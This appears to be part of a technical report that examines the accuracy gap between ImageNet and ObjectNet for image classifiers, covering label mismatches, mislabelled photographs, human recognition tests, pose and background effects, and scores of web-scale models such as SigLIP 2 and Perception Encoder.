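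### Classes that no scoring rule can repair

Some mismatches remain under every rule, because ImageNet has no suitable class or uses the same word for something else. These mismatches may help explain why ResNet-152 did well on plungers, safety pins and drills in the 2019 study, but badly on French presses, pitchers and plates.

The three easy classes have clear counterparts in "plunger", "safety pin" and "power drill". "Power drill" is slightly narrower than "drill", but most drills in people's homes are probably power drills.

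French presses have the worst match of the six, "espresso maker". A French press is a jug with a filter pushed down by hand, while an espresso maker forces hot water through the coffee under pressure, so a network that has learned the difference should not choose that label. In Borji's early run of AlexNet on box crops, the top prediction was counted as correct for only 3 of 107 French presses, even though the code also accepted "espresso". "Coffeepot" would arguably be a better label, but it counts as wrong.

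For plates, the problem may be the meaning of the word. ImageNet's classes are in order of their WordNet numbers, according to *imagenet 1k*, Hugging Face's page for a copy of the dataset. Classes with related meanings tend to be close together. For example, one of the two classes called "crane" comes between two wading birds, and the other is among the manufactured objects, between "cradle" and "crash helmet".

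In ImageNet's class list, "plate" comes between "menu" and "guacamole", at the start of a long run of foods, rather than between "plastic bag" and "plate rack" among the manufactured objects. The class therefore probably means a plate of food, such as a main course. ObjectNet's plates must be mostly empty, because a full plate can't be stood on its edge to match an assigned rotation. A network that has learned to recognise meals could easily fail on these plates.

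The order of the list shows which meaning ImageNet's organisers intended, but not what the photographs look like. Pictures of meals usually show the plate too, and some might show little else. Looking through the class's training photographs would show how different they are from ObjectNet's. "Cup", the only accepted label for ObjectNet's 159 drinking cups, is in a similar place on the list, between "espresso" and "eggnog". The intended meaning may matter less there, because a photograph of a drink nearly always shows its container.

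ImageNet's label for benches is "park bench", which suggests outdoor photographs, while ObjectNet's workers photographed benches in four kinds of rooms. In Borji's early run, AlexNet had the right label among its first five guesses for only 4 of 132 ObjectNet benches. If ImageNet's photographs mostly show slatted benches on grass or paths, the network may have learned a type of bench that few people keep at home, or it may rely on the outdoor setting. Besides inspecting the photographs, a tester could cover the surroundings of ImageNet's park benches and see whether accuracy falls sharply. If it did, the missing outdoor setting would be a likely cause of the low score on ObjectNet.

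The label for pitchers, by contrast, seems to fit. "Pitcher, ewer" is among the manufactured objects, so it does not mean a baseball player. Networks may be misclassifying pitchers as "water jug" or something similar, in which case 113-way scoring would help. But "teapot", "vase" and "measuring cup" are also overlap classes, so networks could still confuse pitchers with them.

Borji's early AlexNet run also gives a rough estimate of how much mismatched classes lower accuracy overall. It covers 26 classes, one of which is left out here because it has only three photographs. Eight of the remaining 25 appear in the two tables of imperfect matches above: alarm clocks, baskets, benches, bicycles, bread loaves, butcher's knives, chairs and French presses. AlexNet's average top-1 accuracy was 8.1% on these eight classes and 17.6% on the other 17. Its average top-5 accuracy was 21.8% and 34.2%, respectively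 (own calculations).

The two tables contain 22 of the 113 overlap classes. If the mismatch lowers AlexNet's accuracy on each of them by 9.5 points, as in this sample, it lowers the network's average accuracy by about 2 points. More accurate networks can lose more. If ResNet-152 also did less than half as well on mismatched classes, the mismatch would account for about 3 of the 40 to 45 points in the original gap (own rough calculations).

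These estimates are based on eight classes, which may be difficult for other reasons too. How well the labels match also poorly predicts accuracy on individual classes. AlexNet got 20% of bicycles and 19% of chairs right, more than its average for the well-matched classes, although many ordinary bicycles and chairs fit none of the accepted labels. It got only 2% of candles right, even though ImageNet has a class called "candle".

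## How many ObjectNet images are mislabelled or unrecognisable?

Probably no more than about 5% of the photographs in the overlap classes are mislabelled or unrecognisable, too few to explain much of an accuracy drop of 40 to 45 points. According to a 2026 estimate based on two AI models, at least 436 photographs, or 2.3%, have wrong labels, but most of these could be the models' mistakes. In a small early trial, people recognised about 95% of ObjectNet's objects. In a later, much larger experiment, people did as well on ObjectNet as on ImageNet, although the researchers had picked clear photographs.

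### What wrong labels do to a score

If 2.3% of the labels are wrong, even a perfect classifier can score only about 97.7%. A weak classifier loses less, because it would have got most of those photographs wrong anyway. ResNet-152 scored 29% on ObjectNet in 2019, and correct labels would have raised that by about 0.7 points. If 5% of the photographs were impossible to get right for any reason, the loss would be 1.5 points. For a classifier that scores 90%, wrong labels on 2.3% of the photographs lower the score by about 2 points (own calculations, which assume that the affected photographs are otherwise as easy as the rest).

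ImageNet has wrong labels too. Volkov and colleagues re-labelled its validation photographs and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8% of photographs that show nothing from the 1,000 classes. The rate may differ for household objects, because this figure covers all of ImageNet, including snakes that only experts can tell apart. The errors don't necessarily lower ImageNet scores by 12 points, because networks trained on ImageNet seem to learn some of its labelling habits, which don't help them on ObjectNet. EVA-02, for example, scores 91.3% on the original labels and 91.4% on the corrected ones, leaving out photographs with no valid class.

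### How wrong labels could get in

Workers confirmed on their phones that each photograph showed the requested object and was not too blurry. Reviewers then checked every image and rejected only clear violations. Barbu and colleagues still trusted the difficult photographs because workers tended to get either almost everything right or almost everything wrong, so a strange picture from a reliable worker probably shows the right object.

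That argument applies better to carelessness than to honest misunderstandings. A conscientious worker might read "bath towel" and photograph a large hand towel, and a lenient checker would probably accept the photo.

Borji's examples of wrong labels include a pillow, a skirt and a tray. Other photographs had the right label but were hard to recognise, such as a sock and a shovel hidden by the hands holding them, a printer in dim light, and a pet food container identifiable only by its printed text. His appendix shows 70 photographs that he thought people would find hard, including seven printers and six remote controls (own count). He did not estimate how common such photographs are.

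He also listed classes that are easily confused:

- bath towels, bed sheets and hand towels
- sandals, running shoes and men's dress shoes
- T-shirts, dresses, sweaters, suit jackets and skirts
- rulers, spatulas, pens and matches
- padlocks and combination locks

For some of these, it isn't clear what would count as a wrong label. A padlock with a number dial, for example, is both a padlock and a combination lock. Volkov and colleagues gave such objects two labels when they re-labelled ImageNet, but ObjectNet allows only one.

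### The two-model estimate

Volkov and colleagues estimated the number of wrong ObjectNet labels without re-labelling the photographs. They reasoned that a label may be wrong if two very different models give the same answer and it contradicts the label. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, one of the models from their crop experiment. GPT-5.4 generates a free-text name for the object, and software then finds the closest ImageNet class name. SigLIP2-g compares the picture with the class names directly.

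The team first took ImageNet photographs from the classes shared with ObjectNet and kept those on which the two models agreed. The models' shared answer differed from the corrected ImageNet label in 5.30% of cases. The team treated these mismatches as model errors.

On ObjectNet, the models agreed on 11,916 of the 18,574 photographs, and their answer contradicted the label in 8.96% of them, or about 1,068. If the models share mistakes as often as they do on ImageNet, about 632 of these contradictions are their fault (own calculations). The rest would be wrong labels:

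(8.96% − 5.30%) × 11,916 ≈ 436

The photographs found to be mislabelled make up 2.3% of those in the overlap classes. Volkov and colleagues call this a lower bound, and it excludes the 6,658 photographs on which the models disagreed. If labels were wrong equally often in that group, the total would be about 680 mislabelled photographs, or 3.7% (own calculation).

### Do the models err equally often on both datasets?

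The estimate assumes that the two models share mistakes at the same rate on ImageNet and ObjectNet, which the paper calls "consistent model behaviour". Each additional percentage point of shared mistakes on ObjectNet would lower the estimate by 119 photographs. The estimate would fall to zero if shared mistakes were 1.7 times as common on ObjectNet as on ImageNet (own calculations).

An increase of that size is plausible. Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023), in *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, tested CLIP on cropped photographs from both datasets after removing mislabelled ones. One version got 7.9% wrong on ImageNet and 14.2% on ObjectNet, 1.80 times as many. A version with larger input images got 8.0% and 13.1% wrong, 1.64 times as many. If the shared mistakes of GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g rose by the smaller factor, only about 30 of the 436 wrong labels would remain, and none would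 remain with the larger factor (own calculations). The real increase may be smaller, because both models are newer than CLIP and probably agree mostly on the easier photographs.

Volkov and colleagues chose these models because, based on the team's earlier work, they considered the models' errors uncorrelated. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), the earlier work, tested SigLIP 2 with an older OpenAI model, GPT-4o. In one example, both models gave the label "scuba diver" to a photograph whose corrected labels are "T-shirt", "sunglasses" and "bubble". The 5.30% on ImageNet also suggests that the errors are related, since two models with unrelated errors would rarely pick the same wrong class out of 1,000.

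The datasets are also scored differently. ImageNet's corrected labels allow several answers per photograph but ObjectNet's allow only one, so if both models name another object in an ObjectNet scene, this counts as evidence of a wrong label. Scoring ImageNet by its original single labels raises the error rate by 5.1 points for GPT-5.4 and 2.3 points for SigLIP2-g. Some of that rise comes from original labels that were wrong, but the estimate for ObjectNet is based on a difference of only 3.7 points.

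An imperfect label mapping can also inflate the figure. If both models call a French press a "coffeepot", the photograph is counted as mislabelled even though ObjectNet's label is correct. The 22 classes with imperfect matches have 3,367 photographs. If both models gave the same unlisted answer for about one in eight of these, that would account for all 436 photographs counted as mislabelled (own calculation).

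The same method gives much higher rates for ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that ResNets misclassify. The shared answer contradicts the label in 14.80% of cases, compared with 2.57% for the same classes in ImageNet. Selecting photographs this way may well gather wrong labels, but it also gathers photographs that are hard for every model, and the method can't distinguish between them.

The estimate could also be too low. Kisel and colleagues asked annotators to look again at difficult ImageNet photographs for which GPT-4o had contradicted their first corrections. In about half of these cases, the annotators adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to their own. Some of the 5.30% may therefore come from errors remaining in the corrected labels, in which case Volkov and colleagues subtracted too much. The most direct check would be to have people look at the 1,068 contradicted ObjectNet photographs.

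### A rough check from the hardest photographs

Taesiri and colleagues checked labels by hand when they built ImageNet-Hard, a set of images that CLIP got wrong in all 324 crops. They started with 13,925 images from seven datasets, including ObjectNet. They removed 295 that were obviously unusable, such as a black rectangle labelled "great white shark", and another 2,280 whose labels did not convince student reviewers. They estimated that 14.7% of the final 10,980 images still had faulty labels. Altogether, about 30% of the original images had a faulty or doubtful label (own calculation).

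CLIP failed on every crop for 6.9% of the ObjectNet photographs in the overlap classes, or about 1,280. If 30% of those have bad labels, about 380 photographs are mislabelled, or 2% of the total in these classes (own calculation). This is close to the two-model estimate, but the 30% is an average over very different datasets, some of which contain sketches or deliberately damaged pictures. The calculation also misses mislabelled photographs for which CLIP happened to give the listed answer on at least one of the 324 crops.

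### How well people recognise the objects

Barbu and colleagues reported human accuracy of around 95%, a preliminary result from seven annotators who had to say which objects were present in a scene. The paper doesn't give the number of photographs or explain how the team scored the answers.

Borji objected that the annotators' task differs from recognising a single object. If they could name several objects, their 95% is closer to a top-5 than a top-1 score. Barbu and colleagues attributed the errors people consistently made on some photographs to unusual examples of an object and uninformative viewpoints. Wrong labels would also lower the score, so the remaining 5% is a rough figure for mislabelled and unrecognisable images combined.

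People can do slightly better than that on ImageNet. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) reports that the best human labeller in an earlier study was right on 99.0% of photographs from ImageNet's object classes, with any valid label counting as correct. But this is the best individual's score, on a different task.

Mayo and colleagues, who include several of ObjectNet's creators, later tested people on both datasets under the same conditions. They selected 2,500 photographs from each dataset, covering 50 shared classes, and cropped them to the object. Online workers saw a photograph for one of six durations, from 17 milliseconds to 10 seconds, followed by a scrambled pattern that interrupts visual processing. They then chose one of the 50 class names. Seven people saw each photograph at each duration, and the final data contain 200,382 answers from 2,647 workers.

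With 10 seconds to look, the online workers were right about 90% of the time. Twelve people who took the test in a laboratory, with fewer distractions, were right nearly 100% of the time. Human accuracy was about the same on both datasets. Mayo, Lu and colleagues (2022) had already concluded in *Growing ObjectNet*, an interim report on the project, that ObjectNet is "not significantly harder for humans".

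The laboratory result is based on a small sample. The experiment used 200 photographs, half of them from ObjectNet, and three people saw each photograph at each viewing duration. The 10-second score for ObjectNet therefore comes from about 300 answers (own calculation).

The choice of photographs also favoured ObjectNet. The team selected ObjectNet photographs in which the object was centred and clear after cropping, but used every ImageNet validation photograph of the 50 classes. It also chose classes that were unlike each other, so people did not have to distinguish between similar objects such as bath towels and bed sheets. The experiment shows that people can easily recognise a large part of ObjectNet, but it provides little evidence about the photographs that Borji found most difficult.

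After the test, the team discarded 229 photographs that were mislabelled, unrecognisable, badly cropped or seen twice by the same worker. Of these, 85 came from ObjectNet and 144 from ImageNet, or 3.4% and 5.8% of their samples (own calculation). A few percent of ObjectNet's photographs may therefore have been faulty, even in this favourable selection.

On the photographs that remained, ResNet-152 still scored much lower on ObjectNet (64.5%) than on ImageNet (90.3%). The next table groups these photographs by the shortest viewing time at which most online workers recognised the object.

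| Viewing time people needed | ResNet-152 on ImageNet | ResNet-152 on ObjectNet | Gap in points (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 milliseconds | 93.8% | 85.5% | 8.3 |
| 50 milliseconds | 96.4% | 83.8% | 12.6 |
| 100 milliseconds | 93.7% | 68.7% | 25.0 |
| 150 milliseconds | 86.8% | 60.4% | 26.4 |
| 250 milliseconds | 78.5% | 46.0% | 32.5 |
| 10 seconds | 72.7% | 30.7% | 42.0 |

The ImageNet scores may be somewhat too high, because the team adapted the network to the 50 classes using parts of ImageNet's training and validation sets, and the test photographs also came from the validation set. Wrong labels can't explain the low ObjectNet scores in the last row, because most people chose the official label for these photographs when given 10 seconds, while ResNet-152 got more than two thirds of them wrong.

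## Do rotation, viewpoint and background explain what is left?

Unusual poses probably explain much of the gap that remains after cropping, but the 2019 study's breakdown is weak evidence for this. ResNet-152's accuracy differed by 15 to 20 percentage points between the best and worst rotations, viewpoints and rooms. Chance could produce nearly all of that difference for rooms and about two thirds for viewpoints. Later experiments are stronger evidence. Networks still do much worse on ObjectNet when researchers crop the photographs in both datasets to the object, and they often misclassify large, isolated objects turned on their side.

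### The breakdown by rotation, viewpoint and room

Every ObjectNet photograph comes with the rotation, viewpoint and room that the app requested. Barbu and colleagues used this information to analyse ResNet-152's results on the overlap classes. For each class, they ranked the settings by accuracy, then averaged the accuracies across classes at each rank. The "best room" can therefore be a different room for each class, and might combine mugs in kitchens with pillows in bedrooms.

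Ranking within classes makes sense because the easiest room for a plate may be the hardest for a pillow, and a simple average for each room would hide such differences.

Accuracy differed by 15 points between the best and worst backgrounds, 20 between rotations and 15 between viewpoints. Barbu and colleagues argued that the results would be fairly uniform if these properties didn't affect the network. They also wrote that accuracy is "mostly restored" to the ImageNet level if one keeps only the better settings. A NeurIPS 2019 peer reviewer considered this crucial because it seemed to rule out other main causes of the drop, such as lighting.

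### How much of the difference could be chance

Ranking the settings within each class by accuracy creates a gap between the top and bottom ranks even if the settings have no effect. Suppose a network recognises mugs equally well in all four rooms. With a limited number of photographs, it will still score higher in some rooms than in others by chance, and the ranking puts the highest-scoring room first. Averaging over 113 classes doesn't cancel this out, because the top rank combines the highest score from every class and the bottom rank combines the lowest.

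The size of this effect is easy to estimate. The overlap classes have 164 photographs on average, or about 41 per room. At an accuracy of 29%, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error, is

√(0.29 × 0.71 ÷ 41) ≈ 0.07, or 7 points.

The highest and lowest of four such scores differ by 2.06 standard errors on average, and the highest and lowest of three differ by 1.69. The next table compares the resulting differences (own estimates) with the reported ones.

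| Property | Settings | Photographs per class and setting | Standard error in points | Difference expected from chance | Reported difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 4 | 41 | 7.1 | about 15 | 15 |
| Viewpoint | 3 | 55 | 6.1 | about 10 | 15 |

These estimates assume that the photographs are independent and spread evenly over the settings, and that every class has the same accuracy. The last assumption is clearly wrong, since ResNet-152 got 60 to 80% of plungers right but under 5% of plates. Allowing for unequal accuracy lowers the estimates. If half the classes had 9% accuracy and the other half 49%, chance would produce differences of about 13 and 9 points (own calculation). Allowing for uneven numbers of photographs across the settings raises the estimates slightly.

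There could still be a real effect. The square of the reported difference is roughly the sum of the squares of the real difference and the difference due to chance, so a reported difference of 15 points with 10 points of chance leaves a real difference of about √(15² − 10²) ≈ 11 points, not 5. By this method, the real difference between the best and worst setting would be 11 to 12 points for viewpoint and 3 to 8 for background (own rough estimates). Rounding in the reported figures strongly affects the background estimate.

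Rotation is harder to check because, with 50 rotations, a class has only about three photographs of each. If Barbu and colleagues had ranked all 50 separately, chance would have produced a difference of around 90 points between the best and worst, because some rotations would have three right answers and others none. They must have grouped the rotations or summarised them in some other way, but they don't say how. Chance would produce a difference of about 18 points with five equal groups and about 22 with six (own calculations). Barbu and colleagues warned that some rotations were missing for some classes and that the lower-ranked ones contained few photographs.

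Rotation, viewpoint and background could still lower accuracy. The labels record what the app asked for, and workers didn't always manage the requested rotation, which would hide part of a real effect. The comparison also covers only differences within ObjectNet. If bedrooms, kitchens, living rooms and bathrooms all look equally unlike the backgrounds in ImageNet, a network could do equally badly in all four.

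### Does keeping the better settings restore accuracy?

Switching to the best background, rotation and viewpoint would gain less than the 50 points the three differences add up to. Those differences compare the best setting with the worst, while ResNet-152's 29% is an average over all settings. If that average lies midway between best and worst, the switch gains half of each difference, or 7.5 points for background, 10 for rotation and 7.5 for viewpoint. Even if these gains add up fully, they close 25 points of the 40 to 45 point gap and raise accuracy to 54%, still 15 to 20 points below accuracy on ImageNet (own calculations).

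Barbu and colleagues may instead have selected the best combinations of settings, but then chance would affect the result even more. Four rooms and three viewpoints make 12 combinations, each with about 14 photographs per class. Even if all 12 were equally hard, the best would score about 20 points above the average by chance, so accuracy would appear to rise from 29% to 49%. Including all 50 rotations makes 600 combinations, many of which would score 0% or 100% based on a single photograph (own calculations). The paper doesn't report the restored accuracy or how many settings it took to reach it.

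A tester could avoid the problem by choosing the best settings on half of the photographs and measuring accuracy on the other half. Alternatively, the tester could decide beforehand which settings are typical, such as upright chairs and plates in kitchens, and compare those with the rest. The second test would be closer to the original argument about familiar poses and places, because a setting that happens to give a high score need not be a familiar one.

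Even a real difference between settings can have an indirect cause. A broom photographed from its end fills less of the picture than one photographed from the side, so viewpoint affects object size. Someone may also have to hold the object in an odd pose, and their hand can cover part of it. In *Growing ObjectNet*, Mayo and colleagues reported from preliminary experiments that models adapt fairly easily to artificial obstructions but not to real ones. If hands cause some of the errors, those errors will appear to come from the pose in a breakdown by rotation.

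### What happened when the team trained on ObjectNet

As a second argument for their explanation, Barbu and colleagues made a one-time exception to their rule against training on ObjectNet and retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on some of the dataset's photographs. If the drop came from peculiarities of the photographs that a network can learn quickly, training on a few examples should have fixed it. The table shows top-1 accuracy.

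| Training photographs per class | 113 overlap classes | All 313 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | not reported |
| 8 | 39% | 23% |
| 16 | 45% | 28% |
| 64 | 50% | 31% |

For comparison, the team cited a survey of 11 other datasets, in which eight pictures per class had raised accuracy by about 37 points. ObjectNet's gain was smaller, at 10 points, but the starting points differed. The survey's gains seem to be relative to networks trained on a single picture per class, whereas ResNet-152 had already learned the overlap classes from ImageNet. It had therefore already learned much of what a network would learn from the first few pictures in another dataset.

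The gain of 21 points with 64 photographs per class closes about half of the original gap and leaves ResNet-152 about 19 to 24 points below its ImageNet accuracy (own calculation).

The last layer turns the 2,048 numbers that describe a picture into a score for each class, so retraining it changes which pictures the network assigns to each class. A network that learned "plate" from pictures of meals can learn that ObjectNet's plates are empty, and French presses no longer need to look like espresso makers to be classified correctly. Because the training pictures show only the overlap classes, retraining also discourages answers outside them, such as "refrigerator". This corrects much of the mismatch between the two sets of labels.

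Retraining the last layer can also partly make up for the framing, by giving more weight to the faint signs of a small mug and less to those of the table beneath it. But it can't recover a handle that was lost when the software shrank the photograph, because the earlier layers stay the same.

The remaining errors could therefore have several explanations. The fixed layers may represent upside-down objects poorly, as Barbu and colleagues believed, or they may represent small objects poorly. There may also have been too few examples to train the last layer, which has over 230,000 weights. Eight photographs per class make 904 in total, and even 64 per class is only a twentieth of ImageNet's average (own calculations).

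Repeating the experiment on photographs cropped to the object would rule out some of these explanations. Comparing ObjectNet with new photographs of upright objects, taken in the same homes, would help even more. If a network learned quickly from the upright objects but slowly from ObjectNet's, pose would be the likely reason. ObjectNet's licence is an obstacle to the first experiment, and nobody could run the second without taking the new photographs.

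### Cropping both datasets to the object

The viewing-time experiment by Mayo and colleagues comes closest to a test with equal framing, because it used cropped photographs from both datasets. Cropping should remove most of the differences in object size and position, and most of the clutter. ResNet-152 still scored 26 points lower on ObjectNet (own calculation).

Other networks show the same pattern. The next table lists four ImageNet-trained networks that the team adapted to the experiment's 50 classes. The "easiest" photographs are those that most people recognised after 17 milliseconds, and the "hardest" are those that took most people the full 10 seconds.

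| Network | Easiest, ImageNet | Easiest, ObjectNet | Gap in points (own calculation) | Hardest, ImageNet | Hardest, ObjectNet | Gap in points (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 91.9% | 76.1% | 15.8 | 55.4% | 18.3% | 37.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 94.4% | 80.3% | 14.1 | 64.7% | 27.0% | 37.7 |
| EfficientNet-L | 95.0% | 75.2% | 19.8 | 64.3% | 23.2% | 41.1 |
| MAE ViT-B/16 | 94.4% | 84.6% | 9.8 | 75.1% | 32.5% | 42.6 |

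Training on more ImageNet photographs helped with the easy part of ObjectNet but much less with the hard part. The team also trained versions of ResNet-152 on random portions of ImageNet. Going from 20% of the training photographs to all of them cut the gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet accuracy from 29 points to 8 on the easiest photographs. On the hardest, accuracy rose from 14% to 31% on ObjectNet but from 44% to 73% on ImageNet, so the gap grew from 31 to 42 points (own calculations). ImageNet seems to contain few examples of whatever makes the hard ObjectNet photographs difficult.

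Unusual poses fit that description, but so do other things. ObjectNet's workers never saw a sample picture of the object they had to photograph, so their objects may be less typical than ImageNet's. Mayo and colleagues describe the harder photographs as having difficult lighting, more obstructions and sometimes blur. They also compared viewing times for ImageNet photographs with another team's descriptions of 16 properties, such as pose and lighting, and found no correlation, so viewing times can't be used as a measure of pose. Borji listed object instances, occlusion, viewpoint and rotation as reasons for the gap that remained after cropping, but didn't measure them separately.

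The data for a better test already exist. Researchers could crop every photograph to Borji's bounding box and use ObjectNet's rotation labels to compare upright objects with rotated ones of the same class. No published study seems to have done this.

### Large, isolated objects in odd poses

Experiments with computer-generated pictures can change only an object's pose. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) used 3D models of 51 objects from ImageNet's classes. Each object appeared large and without a background, upright or turned, and people and networks chose between two names for it.

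Five image-recognition networks chose the right name for 99.6% of upright objects but only 67.1% of turned ones, where guessing would give 50%. People with unlimited time got 98.9% of the turned objects right. The same networks scored between 91% and 100% when the objects were at most 10 degrees from upright, so the artificial look of the pictures can't explain the networks' errors.

The drop of 32 points is larger than it would be for random poses, though, because the team deliberately included many poses that another network, a large EfficientNet, had misclassified. These made up 45 of the 96 turned pictures, although EfficientNet fails on only about 14.5% of random poses according to the paper. The five networks scored 80.0% on the poses that EfficientNet got right and 54.2% on those it got wrong. Weighting these scores by EfficientNet's failure rate on random poses gives about 76%, a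 drop of 23 points from upright (own rough calculation).

The earlier *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (Abbas and Deny, 2022) tested 38 networks on 17 objects, turning each object step by step around three axes instead of selecting poses in this way. ResNet-50 recognised each object over 90% of the time when it was nearly upright. In other poses, accuracy fell by 14.5 to 45.5 points depending on the network, and by 29.5 on average. Networks did worst on objects turned by 90 degrees.

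Drops of this size could account for the 26 points that separate ResNet-152's scores on cropped ObjectNet and ImageNet photographs. But both experiments used objects for which pose matters a great deal. Ollikka and colleagues required a clear upright position, which excluded objects such as pens, and most of the objects in the earlier experiment were vehicles and furniture. ObjectNet has many objects that people put down any way round, such as bananas, hammers and safety pins, and ImageNet probably already shows these in a wide range of rotations. The average effect on ObjectNet should therefore be smaller.

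Changing only the viewpoint may lower accuracy less than turning the object. Abbas and Deny also tested their networks on about 10,000 pictures from videos in which people walked around ordinary objects. Someone walking around a chair sees its back and sides, but rarely its underside. Accuracy on these pictures was 5.2 points lower on average than on ImageNetV2, a newer test set that imitates ImageNet and mostly shows objects from familiar angles.

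Most of the weaker networks did worse when Abbas and Deny turned the background upside down or sideways behind the object, so they evidently used it as a clue. The strongest networks did better without any natural background, perhaps because an upright scene behind a tilted object misled them. ObjectNet's photographs often show an oddly placed object in an ordinary room, so removing the room might help a stronger network more than a weaker one.

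Some newer models handle odd poses much better. In Ollikka and colleagues' experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash named 97.7% of the turned objects correctly, almost as many as people did, while GPT-4o reached 84.8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 62.5%. Later models can still have trouble recognising rotation itself. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) asked models whether one picture was a rotated version of another. For letters in Times New Roman, GPT-5.2 recognised only 53% of the true matches and Gemini 2.5 Pro 79%. Models did better on photographs than on sketches, which suggests that they relied more on recognising the object than on working out how it had turned. This matters less for a test like ObjectNet, where models only have to name the object.

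### Why pose and size don't add up

ObjectNet's objects are often both small and oddly placed, and Abbas and Deny tested that combination as well. When they turned objects around all three axes and also changed their size, accuracy fell by 24.5 to 78.2 points compared with ordinary poses. For most networks, a simple rule predicted the result:

accuracy with both changes ≈ accuracy with the size change alone × accuracy with the rotation alone

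As an invented example, suppose a network recognises all large upright objects, 70% of small upright ones and 60% of large rotated ones. If the two effects multiply, it recognises 42% of objects that are both small and rotated. The gain from correcting size or rotation then depends on which is corrected first. Enlarging the objects first adds 18 points, and turning them upright adds another 40. In the opposite order, turning them upright adds 28 points and enlarging them adds 30.

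If ObjectNet works the same way, the number of points lost to pose depends on whether the photographs are cropped. Cropping would add relatively little accuracy while the objects are still in odd positions, and the errors that remain after cropping would overstate what a network would gain from upright objects in uncropped photographs.

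## Do models trained on web-scale data still show the gap?

The gap has closed in published scores for the best models trained on billions of captioned web pictures. Two models from 2025, SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder, get about 88% of ObjectNet photographs and 85% of ImageNet photographs right, but they choose among only 113 class names on ObjectNet, compared with 1,000 on ImageNet. With a classifier trained on ImageNet, the same models score 9 to 11 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. The original gap was 40 to 45 points, and more varied training pictures seem to be an important reason it has shrunk.

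### Scores with class names

CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), has two networks. One turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for text. Training brings the numbers for matching pictures and captions closer together. To classify a photograph, a tester lists the possible class names, and the model picks the one whose numbers are closest to the photograph's. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model needs no labelled examples of the classes.

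SigLIP 2, from Google DeepMind, and Perception Encoder, from Meta, work in much the same way. The table shows zero-shot scores from the CLIP paper and *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang et al., 2025). On ImageNet, all models classified each image into one of 1,000 classes.

| Model | Year | Input width in pixels | ObjectNet classes | ImageNet | ObjectNet | Gap in points (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
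| CLIP | 2021 | 336 | 113 | 76.2% | 72.3% | 3.9 |
| CoCa | 2022 | 576 | 113 | 86.3% | 82.7% | 3.6 |
| LiT-22B | 2023 | 224 | 113 | 85.9% | 87.6% | −1.7 |
| EVA-CLIP-18B | 2024 | 336 | 113 | 83.9% | 83.6% | 0.3 |
| SigLIP 2 (largest) | 2025 | 384 | 113 | 85.0% | 88.0% | −3.0 |
| Perception Encoder (largest) | 2025 | 448 | 113 | 85.4% | 88.2% | −2.8 |
| Perception Encoder (largest) | 2025 | 448 | 313 | 85.4% | 79.0% | 6.4 |

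The last row uses all 313 ObjectNet classes. Bolya and colleagues added it because the usual 113-class test rewards models for doing well on ImageNet's classes. Accuracy falls by 9 points, partly because there are more names to choose from. The other 200 classes may also be harder.

The number of candidate names can matter even more. When Janouskova and colleagues made SigLIP 2 choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes on both datasets, it scored 82.1% on ImageNet and 60.7% on whole ObjectNet photographs. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) reports 83.0% on ObjectNet for a version with nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, 82.5%. The most likely reason for this 22-point difference on ObjectNet is the number and wording of the candidate names, although the two tests may also have used different versions of the model or prepared the photographs differently.

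ImageNet's faulty labels also make the gap look smaller. They most lower the scores of models that have not learned ImageNet's labelling habits. Volkov and colleagues found that corrected labels raise the scores of multimodal chat models by 5 to 6 points, but those of ordinary classifiers by at most 1.2. The largest SigLIP 2 model scores 88.5% on ImageNet with an earlier set of revised labels, called ReaL, which is half a point above its ObjectNet score. ObjectNet has wrong labels too, but probably fewer.

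In Mayo and colleagues' test of cropped photographs, CLIP was still 5 to 6 points less accurate on ObjectNet with the same 50 class names for both datasets. The newest models would probably show a smaller gap in that test, but the scores in the table don't show how small.

Small differences in accuracy between papers mean little. For the same size of CLIP at 224 pixels, Taesiri and colleagues report 66.3% on ObjectNet, while Tschannen and colleagues list 69.9%.

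There is less evidence for multimodal chat models. Volkov and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on ObjectNet, but only to look for wrong labels. For about 58% of the photographs, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g both gave the official label (own calculation), so GPT-5.4's accuracy is at least that high and could be much higher.

### Scores with a classifier trained on ImageNet

The image encoder in these models can also be tested without class names. Testers leave it unchanged and train one new layer on ImageNet's labelled photographs to assign its output to one of the 1,000 classes. The test then relies on ImageNet's categories again, some of which match ObjectNet's imperfectly.

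*DINOv3* (2025) compares many models this way. The DINOv3 model learned from images without captions, so it can't use class names unless someone adds a text network. The next table combines its results with those for CLIP.

| Model | Input width in pixels | ImageNet | ObjectNet | Gap in points (own calculation) | Gap with class names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 336 | 85.4% | 66.2% | 19.2 | 3.9 |
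| SigLIP 2 (largest) | 512 | 89.1% | 78.6% | 10.5 | −3.0 |
| Perception Encoder (largest) | 448 | 89.3% | 80.2% | 9.1 | −2.8 |
| DINOv3 (largest) | 512 | 88.4% | 79.0% | 9.4 | – |

Perception Encoder is the clearest case, because its image network and input size are the same in both tests. Replacing the class names with an ImageNet classifier raises its ImageNet accuracy by 3.9 points and lowers its ObjectNet accuracy by 8.0 points. The photographs are also the same, so the lost accuracy must come from the step that converts image features into a class label.

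OpenAI's experiments with CLIP split this loss into two parts. Using ImageNet's class names instead of ObjectNet's own, and merging them where necessary, lowers accuracy by 2.3 points. Training a classifier on ImageNet's photographs lowers it by another 3.8, which accounts for the rest of the drop from 72.3% to 66.2%. The first part directly measures how much accuracy CLIP loses to the label mapping. The second part probably includes some mapping loss too, because a classifier trained on photographs of meals may learn a narrower meaning of "plate" than the word conveys.

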